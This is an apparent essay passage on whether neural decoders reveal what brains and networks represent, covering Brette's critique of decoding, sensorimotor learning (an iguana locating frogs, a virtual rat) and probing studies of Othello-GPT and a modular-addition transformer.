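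Brette's test is whether a decoder still works when the stimuli change a great deal. Goodman and colleagues ran a similar test in *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization*. They simulated more natural conditions for two standard models of how the brain locates sounds. Neither model's predictions matched the behaviour of real animals, and they proposed that the brain must use the full pattern of responses.

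### Does the brain use what the decoder finds?

One test is to compare the decoder's performance with the person's. In 2007 Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people while they sorted shapes into categories. A decoder could identify the category from early visual areas, which contain maps of the visual field, and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. Only the patterns in the later area depended on whether the person answered correctly.

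Two descriptions of the study differ on what happened when people made mistakes. Ritchie and colleagues report that the category could not be decoded from the later area on those trials. According to de-Wit and colleagues, the decoder often made the same mistake as the person. The first result could occur even if the pattern had no effect on the answer, because a lapse of attention could both weaken the pattern and cause the mistake. A pattern that matched the person's wrong answer would be better evidence of a link between the pattern and the answer.

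Neither version shows that the early patterns are unused. V1 sends its signals to other visual areas, not directly to the areas that are likely to make the final decision, so information in V1 may affect the decision even if V1's patterns don't track the final answer. A region's activity can also predict behaviour without contributing to it, because the activity correlates with information that the brain uses elsewhere.

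Ritchie and colleagues therefore want a psychological model to connect the patterns to behaviour. One such model says that people decide faster when the evidence is further from the boundary between two answers. For a linear decoder, the distance is

*d* = |*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ − *b*| / √(*w*₁² + … + *w*ₙ²).

In studies by Thomas Carlson and Ritchie, people responded faster to pictures whose brain activity patterns were further from the classifier's boundary between categories. This is more informative than the classifier's accuracy alone, because the model predicts how behaviour varies from one picture to the next. But a clearer picture might both produce a more distinct pattern and be easier to recognise. Ritchie and colleagues agree that these results don't establish what the brain represents.

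Interventions can better test how a signal affects the brain area that receives it. De-Wit and colleagues praise a 2014 study by Timo van Kerkoerle and colleagues, who recorded simultaneously from V1 and a later visual area, V4. Signals from V1 to V4 used a fast rhythm, and signals back to V1 used a slower one. Inducing the fast rhythm in V1 increased activity in V4, and inducing the slower one in V4 increased activity in V1. The study therefore tested how a particular feature of the signal affected a particular receiving area. In people, Vincenzo Romei and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to one brain area while participants looked at large shapes made up of small ones. Faster pulses favoured the small shapes and slower pulses the large ones, so the timing of the stimulation mattered as well as its location.

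Pohl and colleagues (2026) put such results into a common framework with four dimensions. For faces, these are roughly sensitivity (whether an area responds to faces), specificity (whether it responds to faces in particular), invariance (whether the response persists when the angle or lighting changes) and functionality (whether the brain uses the response). Research on the fusiform face area has addressed all four, but a decoder that separates faces from houses mainly tests sensitivity.

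### Whether brains decode

De-Wit, Ekroll and colleagues (2019) defend Shannon's theory in *Is information theory, or the assumptions that surround it, holding back neuroscience?*, a commentary on Brette. They blame the surrounding assumptions, such as taking the receiver and the channel for granted, concentrating on decoding "parts", and supposing that perception gives a true picture of the world. They think that with better assumptions, the theory could help explain how the brain works.

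Brette replies that de-Wit's group still takes the observer's point of view when it asks what the brain might be able to decode, because neurons don't produce angles of stripes any more than they produce wavelengths in nanometres. He is right about the word "decode", but the experiments the group proposes don't depend on it. A researcher can test whether the rate or the timing of firing in V1 better predicts activity in V2 without mentioning stripes. This kind of experiment measures how neurons act on other neurons, which is the description Brette prefers.

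### From the scan to the answer

A researcher might say "her brain represented a face, so she pressed the left button", but the word "face" comes from the researcher's list of pictures. If we call the pattern in her lateral occipital cortex K instead, we know only that K tends to occur when she presses that button. The scan doesn't show what effect K had. The study of V1 and V4 explains a much smaller step, but does so without a label. In its explanation, a fast rhythm in one area increases activity in the other.

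A decoder trained only on faces and houses will label a clock as one or the other, because those are its only two outputs. Researchers can learn more by comparing many kinds of picture. Long Sha and colleagues asked people how similar various animals and objects were, then looked for brain patterns with the same similarity structure. The matching patterns seemed to vary along a continuum from less to more animate, with no sharp division into two classes. A decoder trained to sort them as "animate" or "inanimate" might have scored well, but its two labels would have hidden the continuum.

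Other parts of the brain respond to activity in V1, as the experiment with V4 showed. Something in the brain probably also responds to the patterns that distinguish object categories, because those patterns are linked with correct answers. To confirm this, researchers would need to change the pattern for one category into the pattern for another and see whether the person's answer changed with it. Disrupting the whole area would not be enough, because that would also disrupt everything else the area does.

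## Locating a sound from unlabelled signals

A decoder for brain scans learns from pictures that a researcher has labelled. An animal has no such labels, so it can learn about the world only from its signals and how they change when it moves.

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, compared the brain to a team of engineers exploring the wreck of the Titanic with a remote-controlled vessel. A sea monster has mixed up the connections in the control cable, so the engineers can't interpret the screens and dials, and the levers no longer do what they used to. They can still operate the controls and watch what changes. If one lever changes nearly every reading and another changes only two, the first probably moves the whole vessel and the second a single arm. The engineers should eventually be able to work out what each control does and which readings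 come from which sensors.

The engineers already know that the vessel has cameras and arms, but a brain starts with less information. O'Regan and Noë point out that nothing in the nerve signals from the eye marks them as visual. They differ from other signals in how they change. A blink interrupts the signals from the eye but not those from the ear, and turning the head changes the difference in timing between the signals from the two ears. O'Regan and Noë call these rules sensorimotor contingencies. Some of them would hold even if someone rewired the optic nerve at random. For example, when the eye moves along a long straight line, the line falls on the same receptors before and after, so the signals stay the same however the nerve is wired.

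### The iguana and the frog

Brette argues that perceptual systems have to build their knowledge from relations between sensory signals and actions, and he illustrates this with a fictional iguana that hears a frog. The frog's croak reaches the nearer ear first, so one ear's signal is a delayed copy of the other's:

*L*(*t*) = *R*(*t* − Δ).

Here *L* and *R* are the signals from the left and right ears, and Δ is the delay, which is positive when the sound reaches the right ear first. If the iguana turns its head, one signal is still a copy of the other, but the delay changes.

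The delays below are for an invented iguana with ears 3.4 centimetres apart, calculated without accounting for how sound bends around the head. Frog A is in front of the iguana, 30 degrees to the right, and Frog B is behind it, 150 degrees to the right. Only one frog croaks at a time. The neck signal is whatever the neck's sensors send to the brain, in arbitrary units.

| Head position | Neck signal | Delay for frog A (microseconds) | Delay for frog B (microseconds) |
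|---|---|---|---|
| 30° left | 2 | 87 | 0 |
| Straight ahead | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| 30° right | 7 | 0 | 87 |
| 60° right | 8 | −50 | 100 |

When the iguana's head points straight ahead, both frogs produce the same delay. Turning the head right shortens the delay for A and lengthens it for B, so the relation between neck signal and delay differs for the two frogs. On Brette's account, that relation is what a frog's position means to the iguana.

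The words "frog", "position", "left", "degrees" and "microseconds" belong to the observer, as does the whole first column, since the iguana can't measure angles. The iguana has only two streams of activity and a neck signal. It could detect that one stream matches the other after a shift, that the same shift comes back whenever the neck signal returns to 3, and that the shift disappears at 7 for one source and at 2 for another. It doesn't need to know that the streams come from ears. If the monster swapped the two ears, every delay would change sign, but each direction would still have its own relation between the streams.

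Brette (2013), in *Subjective physics*, had already worked through the details for a robot with two microphones. Subjective physics is his name for the laws that govern an organism's signals and the effects of its actions on them, described using only knowledge that the organism could check. He takes this criterion from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific statement is one that an observation could refute. "The frog is at 30 degrees" is scientific for a biologist who can measure the angle, but Brette calls it "metaphysical" for the iguana, which could never find out that it was false. The iguana could find out whether "if I make this movement, the two signals will coincide" is true by making the movement.

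What the robot can learn depends on what it can do. A robot that can't move could discover the delay, but the delay would have no spatial meaning. A robot with a neck signal could discover that directions form a circle. To learn that one angle is twice another, it also needs a copy of its own motor commands. A second source is then "twice as far round" as the first if repeating the turn that brought the robot to face the first brings it to face the second. The robot still can't learn how far away a source is. It also can't recover the pressure of the sound, because it doesn't know how its microphones turn pressure into current.

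A single short croak may end before the iguana can move. Brette accepts that the iguana then has to infer the whole relation from one neck signal and one delay, using relations it has learned. A neck signal of 3 and a delay of 50 microseconds fit both frogs in the table, so the iguana might mistake a frog behind it for one in front. If the frog croaks again, the iguana can tell which it is by turning its head.

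### The paradox of efficient coding

The iguana can learn from its two ears because their signals are redundant. Anyone who has one signal and knows the delay can predict the other. Efficient coding, as Barlow proposed it, would remove this redundancy.

Suppose each ear delivers a string of a thousand ones and zeros, and the right ear's string repeats the left ear's with a delay of three places. Sending both strings takes 2,000 digits. A sender who has noticed the delay could send the left string, the number three and the few digits needed to start the right string, which takes just over 1,000 digits. A receiver who knows this scheme can rebuild both strings. Other receivers can't find the delay by comparing the strings, because the message contains only one of them, and the digits that encode the delay look just like the rest.

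Brette calls this the paradox of efficient coding. If a reader could find a pattern in a message, the sender could have used the pattern to shorten it. A message with all redundancy removed therefore looks like a series of coin tosses to a reader who has only the message. The more efficient the code, the more the reader has to know in advance, and in the iguana's case the reader has to know the relation it was supposed to learn.

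The argument works against the idea that an efficient code alone could give an animal knowledge of the world, but it is weaker against efficient coding in brains. Real nerves don't remove all redundancy, and a later brain area doesn't have to learn the code from the message if evolution or earlier learning has already built the right connections. The sender also had to detect the relation between the signals before it could remove it. So an animal might learn a law from redundant signals and compress them afterwards. Its knowledge of the law would then lie in the circuits that compress and use the signals, and a scientist who studied only the compressed signal would miss it.

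### Counting the dimensions of space

Brette knew which law he wanted the iguana to find. *Is There Something Out There?* (Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal, 2003) describes a more general procedure by which a simulated organism, with arbitrary connections to its sensors and muscles, could work out a number that describes the space around it.

The idea comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. If a lamp moves to the left, its image on the retina shifts, and turning the eye can bring it back. No turn of the eye can undo a change in the lamp's color from white to green. Poincaré thought that the notion of space develops from the changes an animal can undo by moving.

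To count these changes, the procedure compares three numbers. The first, *m*, is the number of independent ways in which the sensory signals change when only the agent moves. The second, *e*, is the number when only the surroundings move, and the third, *b*, is the number when both do. Changes that either the agent or the surroundings could produce appear in both *m* and *e* but only once in *b*, so their number is

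*d* = *m* + *e* − *b*.

Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018) give a simple example in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*. The agent is a head with two eyes, surrounded by three small lights that move over a sphere. The head and each eye can rotate in three ways, so *m* = 9. Each light can move in two directions, so *e* = 6. If the two sets of changes had nothing in common, *b* would be 15, but it is 12, so they share 9 + 6 − 12 = 3. These three are the rotations of the head, because turning the head affects the eyes in the same way as turning all the lights in the opposite direction.

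In a companion paper, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues gave a virtual rat two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears and eight whiskers. The program mixed these 90 signals at random into 300 inputs. Another random mixture connected 300 motor outputs to the 16 things the rat could control, such as the position of its head and the opening of its eyelids. The algorithm had no description of the sensors, the muscles or the mixing.

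The algorithm found 14 independent changes from the rat's own movements. (It found 14 rather than 16 because, in each eye, the pupil and the eyelids both only alter how much light gets in.) It found another 27 from the surroundings, which were nine lights that could each move in three directions. Only 35 of these 41 changes were independent of one another, which leaves six. Six is correct for a solid object in three-dimensional space, which can shift in three directions and turn in three. The algorithm also worked out motor commands for these six movements. These commands moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas the earlier random commands had moved the head, eyes and eyelids without coordination.

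This is an impressive result for an algorithm that began with 600 unlabelled numbers, but the designers had made its task easier. The rat's inputs depended only on the present state of its body and surroundings. The mathematics also assumes that, while the body stays still, the inputs always reveal what has changed around it. And the designers never moved the rat and the lights at the same time. A real rat in long grass would first have to work out which changes in its inputs it had caused itself.

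The method also works poorly for movements of ordinary size. Laflaquière and colleagues found that the original way of counting worked well when the movements were at most a millionth of a degree, but got steadily worse as they grew. A standard method for curved data gave wrong values for both *m* and *b* at every size of movement. They traced the errors to data that spread much further in some directions than in others, and proposed that the agent adjust its movements to even out the spread.

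*Is there something out there?* describes its procedure as finding the dimension of "what the organism will call physical space", but the organism never labels it as space. The number 6 also depends on what the designers allowed to vary. If they had let all nine lights brighten and dim together, the rat could have cancelled the change by adjusting its pupils, and the same arithmetic should have given seven, although brightness isn't a direction in space. The 3 in Laflaquière's example is ambiguous too, since a creature that slides around on a flat surface can also make three independent movements, two shifts and a turn. Knowing how the movements combine would help, because shifts on a flat surface give the same result in either order and rotations of a head generally don't. Philipona and colleagues reported early success in measuring this, and hoped it would let the algorithm tell shifts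 from turns.

### Who notices the law?

Brette objected to intrinsic coding because it takes an observer to notice a relation between neural responses. The same objection could be made about the signals from the iguana's ears. One signal can be a delayed copy of another in an animal that makes no use of the fact, or on two tape recorders in an empty room. In *Subjective physics*, Brette describes the laws that are available to an organism and deliberately leaves open how the organism extracts them. He says that noticing the delayed copy may require "quite advanced cognitive abilities". Until somebody explains those abilities, Brette is the only one who has noticed the law, so his objection applies to his own account.

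He has a good reply, which is to find a reader. A model that Lloyd Jeffress proposed in 1948 offers a well-known candidate for the delay. Signals from the two ears reach a row of cells along routes that take different times, and each cell fires when the two signals arrive together. A cell whose route from the right ear takes 50 microseconds longer than its route from the left responds when the sound reaches the right ear 50 microseconds early. The cell responds to the relation between the two signals without anyone interpreting its firing, although neuroscientists usually present this as a way of encoding the delay.

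The relation between delay and neck signal is harder, because something has to predict how the delay will change with the next turn. But an iguana could find the frog without learning this relation. Cells that respond when sound reaches the right ear first could make it turn right, and cells that respond when sound reaches the left ear first could make it turn left. The iguana would end up facing either frog in the table, though it might have to turn its whole body to face B. A biologist watching it might say it had learned the relation, even though it had only these two sets of connections.

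If the ears were swapped, the iguana with fixed connections would turn away from frogs for the rest of its life. The one that had learned from the effects of its own movements would make the same mistake at first, but could learn to correct it.

An animal that learns in this way has signals that can contradict its expectations, which the frog with its bug detector may lack. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, philosophers can argue about whether its eye made a mistake. But if an iguana expects the delay to shrink as it turns, its own signals show the error when the delay stays the same, as it would if the sound came from headphones. This is a reasonable basis for saying that the expectation has content, because it can be wrong in a way that makes a difference to the animal.

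This content is limited, though, because the law holds equally for a frog, a loudspeaker playing a recording of a frog, and another iguana. At most, it concerns where something is. The content *frog* would have to come from other things the animal has learned to expect, such as what happens when it bites. *Knowing What?* describes the knowledge in this kind of theory as embodied know-how, a set of expectations and possibilities for action, which seems right for the iguana. This know-how is enough to explain the turn. An iguana can know how to face a frog without having any belief about angles, just as someone can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to state any law of balance.

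### From the croak to the turn

In the iguana with fixed connections, activity in the cells that respond to a delay of 50 microseconds makes the animal turn right. As it turns, other cells become active instead, and it stops turning when the sound reaches both ears at the same time. This explanation doesn't need to mention the frog or include anyone who knows where it is. It accounts for how the iguana comes to face the frog, but not for how far it should jump. For the iguana that learns, Brette describes the law but not how the law leads to a movement.

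The label "the frog's position" fits the relation only under the conditions Brette chose for his robot, where the sources lie on the floor and call one at a time. When two frogs in different directions croak together, each ear receives a mixture, and in general neither signal is a delayed copy of the other. A bird directly overhead produces no delay however the iguana turns its head, so its relation doesn't correspond to any direction on the ground.

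The iguana is fictional, so nobody can record from it to see whether anything in it responds to the relation. The virtual rat moved when the algorithm sent its six commands, but it had no use for the result, and the designers, not the rat, recognised the movement as rigid. A researcher could play sounds to a real animal through earphones and adjust the delay as its head turned, so that the delay sometimes changed in the usual way and sometimes in reverse. If the animal adapted its turning to the reversed sounds, something in it would have to be responding to how the delay depends on its own movement.

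## An Othello network and the colours of the discs

An artificial network is easier to examine than an iguana or a rat, because researchers can read and change every internal number. One small network, Othello-GPT, is a useful case because two teams described its internal states differently. The first team used the terms a human spectator would use, and the second got a much simpler description by changing those terms.

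Othello is played on a board of 64 squares by two players, one placing black discs and the other white. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and every trapped disc then flips to that colour. Discs never leave their squares, but they can change colour many times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares in the order of play and learned to predict the next square. It never received a board, the rules or the colour of any disc, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

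Memorising games can't explain this, because the team trained another network without any of the games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, so the team looked for a representation of the board inside the network.

### Looking for black and white

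Othello-GPT has eight layers. After each layer, the network's state at the latest move is a list of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from this list whether a given square was black, white or empty. Linear probes work like the linear decoders for brain scans, but with one weighted sum for each possible answer. These probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time in every layer.

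A non-linear probe calculates many weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and then takes weighted sums of the results. These extra steps let it find combinations of numbers that a linear probe can't. In the best layer, the probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The team concluded that the network represented the board, but in an essentially non-linear form.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the probe might have computed the board instead of finding it. Li and colleagues' test of the same kind of probe on an untrained network partly answers this. That probe was wrong about 25 per cent of the time, so training must have added most of what the probe found in the trained network. But the comparison doesn't show how much computation the probe did on that information.

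### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the network but changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" before black's move and "yours" before white's. With these labels, a linear probe's accuracy reached 99.6 per cent.

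Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, compared the two sets of labels in an eight-layer network of their own. These are the percentages of squares that their linear probes got right:

| Layer | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
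| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

The new labels work better from layer to layer, while the old ones never improve. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also work in networks trained on variants of the game.

A small calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then the product of the two, with +1 for black and −1 for white:

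| To move | Disc belongs to | *t* | *m* | *m* × *t* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Opponent | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | Player to move | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

Suppose a linear probe has access to *m* and *t*, and outputs "black" whenever *am* + *bt* + *k* is above zero. To classify both black rows correctly, it needs *a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0. Adding these shows that *k* must be positive. To classify both white rows correctly, it needs −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0 and *a* − *b* + *k* < 0, and adding these shows that *k* must be negative. Since *k* can't be both positive and negative, no choice of weights classifies all four rows correctly.

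The players take turns, so "mine" means black about half the time and white the other half. If it were black's turn in nine positions out of ten, "mine" would usually mean black, and a linear probe could still do well. Some weights get three of the four rows right, but when the rows are equally common, the usual training method sets both weights to zero instead, and the probe can only guess.

The non-linear probe has no such difficulty, because its extra step is enough to multiply *m* by *t*:

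*m* × *t* = max(0, *m* + *t*) + max(0, −*m* − *t*) − 1.

If both are +1, for example, the right-hand side is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and if they differ it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. So the survey's worry was partly justified. Li's team wanted each disc labelled black or white, and the probe may well have computed those colours by combining two things in the network that the network itself had no need to combine. But the probe didn't compute the whole board.

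### Why the old labels seemed to half work

A linear probe guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, and most of the improvement from there to 75 per cent comes from identifying the empty squares. A square is empty until someone plays on it and never becomes empty again, so finding the empty squares takes no knowledge of flips or turns. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy partway through the first layer.

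The board starts with four discs and gains one with each move, so about 47 per cent of the squares are empty, averaged over a game. A probe that identified every empty square but classified the discs' colours at random would be right about 73.5 per cent of the time (47 + 53 ÷ 2), close to what Hazineh and colleagues measured.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes that researchers compare any probe's score with a "floor", the score obtainable from simple facts about the input. For Othello, Garg used a record of which player had placed each disc, ignoring every flip. This record predicted black, white or empty with 80 per cent accuracy, while the linear probe scored only 74. For "mine", "yours" and "empty", the floor was 81 per cent and the linear probe scored 99. The probe therefore beat the floor only with the new labels, and it could not have scored so highly on them without information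 about flips.

### Changing a disc inside the network

The decoder's dictum is no more reliable for networks than for brains, so Li and colleagues also intervened to test whether the network used the information the probe decoded. They chose a disc in an unfinished game and adjusted the network's internal numbers little by little until the non-linear probe decoded the disc as the opposite colour. Then they ran the remaining layers, making the same adjustment after each one, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

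If the altered board allowed, say, eight legal moves, the team took the network's eight most likely moves and counted both the illegal ones and the legal ones that were missing. The intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the later layers respond to whatever the team changed, and it makes a list of memorised positions an unlikely explanation.

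Nanda and colleagues got a similar result more simply. For each square, the linear probe for "mine" gave them a list of 512 weights, which they could treat as a direction and add to the network's internal state. Adding it in every layer cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also "erased" discs by adding the direction for "empty", which cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

We can't use these interventions to determine which labels are better in any single position. When black is to move, changing a white disc to black is the same as changing a "yours" disc to "mine", so Li's interventions worked even though the team labelled the discs black and white. The new labels are better across turns because one direction per square works for both players, whereas a direction for "black" would have to reverse after every move.

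Hazineh and colleagues found that changing the board represented in their eight-layer network affected its predictions mainly in the middle layers. Changes in the last two layers had no effect, even though the probes were most accurate there. They also trained a single-layer network, which made legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. They could read much of the board from it with a linear probe, but changing that board didn't change the next move as it should have. In both cases, the researchers could read the board at points where nothing later in the network seemed to depend on it.

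### Whose disc is "mine"?

Nanda and colleagues took their result as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white are natural categories for someone looking at a board, but the network has to predict both players' moves, and the rules are the same for both. With "mine" and "yours", one rule covers both players: a move is legal if it traps "yours" between the new disc and "mine".

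But the new labels also say more than the evidence supports. "Mine" suggests a player who owns some of the discs, but the network plays for neither side. It learned from random games, so it wasn't trained to make either colour win. "The colour of the player to move" would do just as well. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses the more neutral labels "current" and "opponent". Hazineh's team describes the network as acting as the two players in turn, but its account of the network's parts doesn't depend on that description. For example, attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier in the list, and nearly all of those in the third and fourth layers concentrated either on moves by the player to move or on moves by the other player.

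The network might track only whether a step is odd or even, not which player is to move. Nanda's team assigned the labels by counting steps, with black as "mine" at every odd step and white at every even one. These labels match the player to move as long as the players alternate, but a player with no legal move has to pass, and the count then no longer matches the turn. Probing positions after a pass would show which description fits the network better.

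*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a thought experiment in which something calls out moves during your game of Othello, nearly all of them legal. You then discover a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the exact state of your board, and conclude that the caller must be keeping track of the game. The comparison is fair, but Nanda's result implies that, to match Othello-GPT, the caller would have to swap every seed for the other kind after each move, even on squares where nothing had happened.

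Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on what the observer is looking for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that models gravity and has a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would correctly call this code non-linear, but someone who knew that Newton's law uses the square of the distance would also be correct to call it linear.

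### Is there a board at all?

Even if the probes for all sixty-four squares are accurate, the network may represent the squares as sixty-four unrelated facts rather than as a board. An ordinary set of linear probes can't distinguish these possibilities, because it learns a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of a square and a label.

Lee and colleagues tested for shared structure with a more restricted probe. It learns one list of numbers **r** for each square and one list **f** for each label, and uses the network's state to fill in a table **B** that links them. The score for label *c* on square *s* is then

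score(*s*, *c*) = **r**ₛᵀ **B** **f**꜀.

This probe uses the same description of "current" for all 64 squares, and the same description of a square for all three labels. It was still 99 per cent accurate, with little more than half as many adjustable numbers as the linear probes. The lists for the squares also formed a curved surface with the rows and columns in order, although the probe had no information about which squares were neighbours. When the team used the probe to change several squares at once, the network's predictions had almost no errors.

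This makes it unlikely that the network stores only unrelated facts. The order of the rows and columns is weaker evidence of a map, because neighbouring discs often flip together. Li's team saw a rough grid in its own probes and suggested that this correlation might be the cause.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes for particular squares. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for a way to rotate one model's internal states onto another's. In some tests they matched states from the same point in the same game. In others they used no matched examples, and the average similarity between pairs of models ranged from about 73 to 97 per cent.

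They regard this as stronger evidence for a board than the earlier probes, but it seems weaker. Models that have learned the same game could resemble each other because they all represent the recent moves or the legal ones, and the similarity score doesn't distinguish these from a board. The models compared had also learned from only 20,000 games each. On random games, 27 to 38 per cent of their first-choice moves were illegal, so whatever they shared was not yet a reliable representation of the board.

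A better reason to believe that the network represents the board is that researchers have found components of the network that respond to particular parts of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) described individual neurons with decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about the board. Under a typical rule, a neuron is active when one square is empty, the next one along a diagonal is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine". These conditions make a move on the empty square legal. In the sixth of the eight layers (numbered 5 in the paper), such trees accurately predicted the activity of 913 out of 2,048 neurons.

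The team then silenced the neurons for one such pattern. On squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8 per cent of those where a different pattern made it legal. The effect is specific but usually partial, and Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms also contribute. Their trees could describe neurons only in the terms the team provided, so the remaining neurons might follow rules that nobody has thought to put into words.

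Some of the rules are shortcuts. Singh and colleagues quote earlier work on a second-layer neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule doesn't check the colours of the discs. A network can apparently represent the board very accurately by combining many such approximations, which other neurons may correct.

### Boards with the same legal moves

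Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether the network uses a board without looking inside it. They assign each board a 0 or a 1 at random, train the network on a few games labelled with their board's number, and have it predict the number for other games. They repeat this many times with new random assignments. If the network generalises based on the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones.

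The test depends only on whether two boards are the same, so the researcher can call the discs black and white or mine and yours without affecting the result. This removes the problem that made the first probes' results misleading, but the researcher still chooses to test for the board.

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks had only a weak tendency to generalise by board. They tended instead to group positions by their legal next moves. The networks could therefore treat two boards with quite different discs as alike if the player to move had the same legal moves on both.

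This doesn't contradict the results of the interventions. A network could work out the board in its middle layers and then keep only what it needs to choose a move, which would also explain why Hazineh's interventions failed in the last two layers. But it is evidence against the claim that the network has a model of the board that is available for any purpose. The network learned to list legal moves, and working out the board seems to be a step in doing that.

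Other evidence suggests that the network doesn't always need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so a simpler rule might be enough. The board still had some influence, since changing a disc late in the game changed the predictions as expected.

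The training data matters too. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe an earlier finding by Vafa and others that a network trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another opening that led to the same board. Networks trained on random games did not have this fault. Experts avoid most legal moves, so a network trained only on their games can do well by learning which sequences are common.

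Cao and colleagues also tried a label-free measure on the network trained on random games. They recorded how far its internal state moved from one step to the next and looked for unusual changes around illegal moves. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This suggests that the rules leave a faint trace that a researcher can find without labelling any discs.

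All these networks are small and specialised. The original has about 25 million adjustable numbers and a vocabulary of 60 moves. Researchers can compute the exact board after every move, so they knew what to look for, but their first description still didn't fit the network.

### The next move without the labels

Most of the explanation still holds if we replace "the disc on D3 is mine" with "the network is in state K". Attention heads bring in information about earlier moves, the middle layers enter K, neurons that respond to K together with two other states become active, and the network becomes more likely to predict a particular square next. None of these steps depends on anyone knowing that K concerns a disc, or that the list of squares is a game. Researchers can follow this chain further than in any of the brain cases, though silencing neurons has only a partial effect, which shows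 that the chain has gaps.

The label "black" fails when the turn changes, because the network state that goes with a black disc on one move goes with a white disc on the next. "Mine" works on both players' turns, and "same colour as the player to move" works equally well without implying that the network is a player. "The board" is a good label for what the probes find in the middle layers of a network trained on random games, but a poor one for how such networks generalise to new tasks and for the network trained on championship games.

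Later layers respond to whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", since changing this in the middle of the network changes the predicted moves. Colour alone doesn't determine which moves are legal, because the legal moves would stay the same if every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player.

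## A network that adds numbers on a clock

Researchers have traced how another small network gets from input to output, with fewer gaps in the explanation than for the Othello network. This network does modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because a clock starts again after 12. In addition modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again at 0, so 3 + 5 = 1.

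In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

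The network arranged the numbers in circles, though *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that it could have placed them along a line, like the marks on a slide rule.

### From two numbers to a score

The network first turns each number *n* into the cosine and sine of an angle *wn*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The trained network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

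The same steps are easier to follow modulo 7. With *k* = 1, *w* is a seventh of a full turn, about 51.4 degrees, and the numbers 0 to 6 sit in order around the circle. The network then multiplies the cosines and sines, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

For *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the first comes to (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, and the second to (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1.

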